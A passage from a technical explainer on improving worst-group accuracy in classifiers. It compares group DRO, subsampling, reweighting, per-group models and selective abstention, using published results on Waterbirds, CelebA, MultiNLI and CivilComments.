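|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Stopping early without group DRO hurt the worst group in the photographs, because ordinary training that ends before the model fits all the data leaves the most errors in the smallest groups. Combining early stopping with group DRO gave an average accuracy 1 to 4 points lower than ordinary training under standard settings.

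Even a regularised model can overfit a small group. On Waterbirds, with a strong weight penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group. This follows the worst-case theorems, in which uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n. With C = 2, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the same adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only about 1 point.

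Fixed weights can achieve the same result as group DRO if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as in logistic regression. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO has a worst loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights lead to a worst loss of 1.0. On MultiNLI, sampling all groups at equal rates gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

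### Subsampling and reweighting on the same data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO is worth the extra complexity. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, such as the step size, and trained five models with each. CivilComments, the fourth data set, consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups based on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

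| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

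Group DRO was clearly better than subsampling only on MultiNLI. Making the groups there equal in size would leave about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Only 7% of the pairs contain the misleading words, so subsampling discards a lot of useful data to remove a minor problem. On the other three data sets, subsampling did about as well as group DRO and took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39.

Ordinary training also did much better than in the earlier tests. On CelebA it reached 79.7%, compared with 47.8% when Sagawa and colleagues tuned it for the worst group. It probably improved because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. Much of the advantage that papers report for new methods may therefore come from unequal tuning.

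Subsampling depends less on regularisation than group reweighting and group DRO do. When the researchers allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with subsampling, 12 with group reweighting and 10.3 with group DRO. This fits the theory that subsampling moves a maximum-margin boundary and reweighting doesn't. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had a higher worst-group error with reweighting but a lower one with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network with subsampling misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, compared with 25.6% for a small network with reweighting. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

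More recent methods have not clearly beaten these results on CelebA. Pan and colleagues tested four methods that retrain only a network's last layer and got worst-group accuracies between 80.7% and 87.5%.

The main practical obstacle is recording which group each example belongs to. Reweighting the classes needs no group labels in training and still improved on ordinary training by 2.7 points on average. But Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in a held-out set to choose the settings for every method. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. A developer who can label only a few thousand examples should therefore label the held-out set first.

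### A separate model for each group

Group DRO and subsampling still produce one model, which can't fit opposite patterns in two groups unless each person's group is one of its inputs. Fitting a separate model for each group removes this constraint but leaves each model with less data. In the trials described earlier, separate models reduced disparities somewhat in the surgical records but raised error for both groups in the preliminary tests of Chen and colleagues.

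In the earlier example with 20 features and 500 minority examples out of 10,000, estimating the weights added about 0.042 times the noise variance to the minority's squared error with a separate model, and about 0.002 times with a shared one. The separate model is therefore better for the minority only if the best shared model's predictions for that group differ from those of the best model for the minority alone by more than √0.04 = 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, on average. With 5,000 minority examples, a difference of about 0.045 standard deviations would be enough.

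Groups small enough to make splitting risky are also too small to show whether it worked. Suppose a separate classifier corrects 5% of the minority's cases and spoils 3%, for a net gain of 2 points. Using the same standards as for the audits, a developer who runs both classifiers on the same test cases needs

2.80² × (0.08 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,560

cases from the minority, three times as many as were available for training. Adding these cases to the training data might improve the classifier more than the split would, but then they could not serve as an independent test.

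A compromise is to share most of the model and let only a few parts, such as the intercept, differ between groups. This needs less data, but *Representation Matters* found that including each person's group as an input tended to make extreme allocations worse. Any group-specific model also requires the group of every new person, which people may not want to disclose and which anti-discrimination law sometimes forbids decision-makers from using.

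### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This usually raises average accuracy on the remaining cases, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that it can lower accuracy for the worst-off group.

They measure confidence as ½·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the classifier gives its own answer. The margin is this number if the answer is right and its negative if it is wrong. For logistic regression, it is proportional to the distance from the boundary. With a threshold t, the classifier abstains on all cases with a margin between −t and t, so its accuracy on the rest is

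P(margin ≥ t) / ( P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t) ).

Suppose the margins follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for the majority and at −0.25 for a minority of 5%. Without abstention, accuracy is 93.3% for the majority, 40.1% for the minority and 90.7% overall. If the classifier abstains on margins between −1 and 1 (t = 1), overall accuracy rises to 97.5% and the majority's to 99.1%, but the minority's falls to 31.8%. More of the minority's margins are below −1 than above 1, so most of the confident predictions that remain are wrong. The classifier also abstains on 67% of the minority's cases and 30% of the majority's, so members of the minority would wait for a human decision more often.

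Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin curves that includes the normal curve, raising the threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below. On CelebA, the worst group started below 50%, and its accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On three other data sets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In one of these, a set of chest X-rays, the worst group was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device. Doctors may not yet have diagnosed these patients.

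A group that starts above 50% can still benefit less from abstention than it should. If the minority's margins in the example were centred at 0.5, setting t = 1 would raise its accuracy from 69% to 82%. A rule that removed the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers from each group would raise it to 93%, with the same overall accuracy. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group from 65% to 75% and the next-worst from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

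Training with group DRO before allowing abstention largely solved this problem in the experiments. It made the groups' margin curves more alike, and abstention then raised the worst group's accuracy on all five data sets. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, the gain was slightly smaller than the equal-shares rule would have produced. Jones and colleagues note that this approach again requires group labels for the training data.
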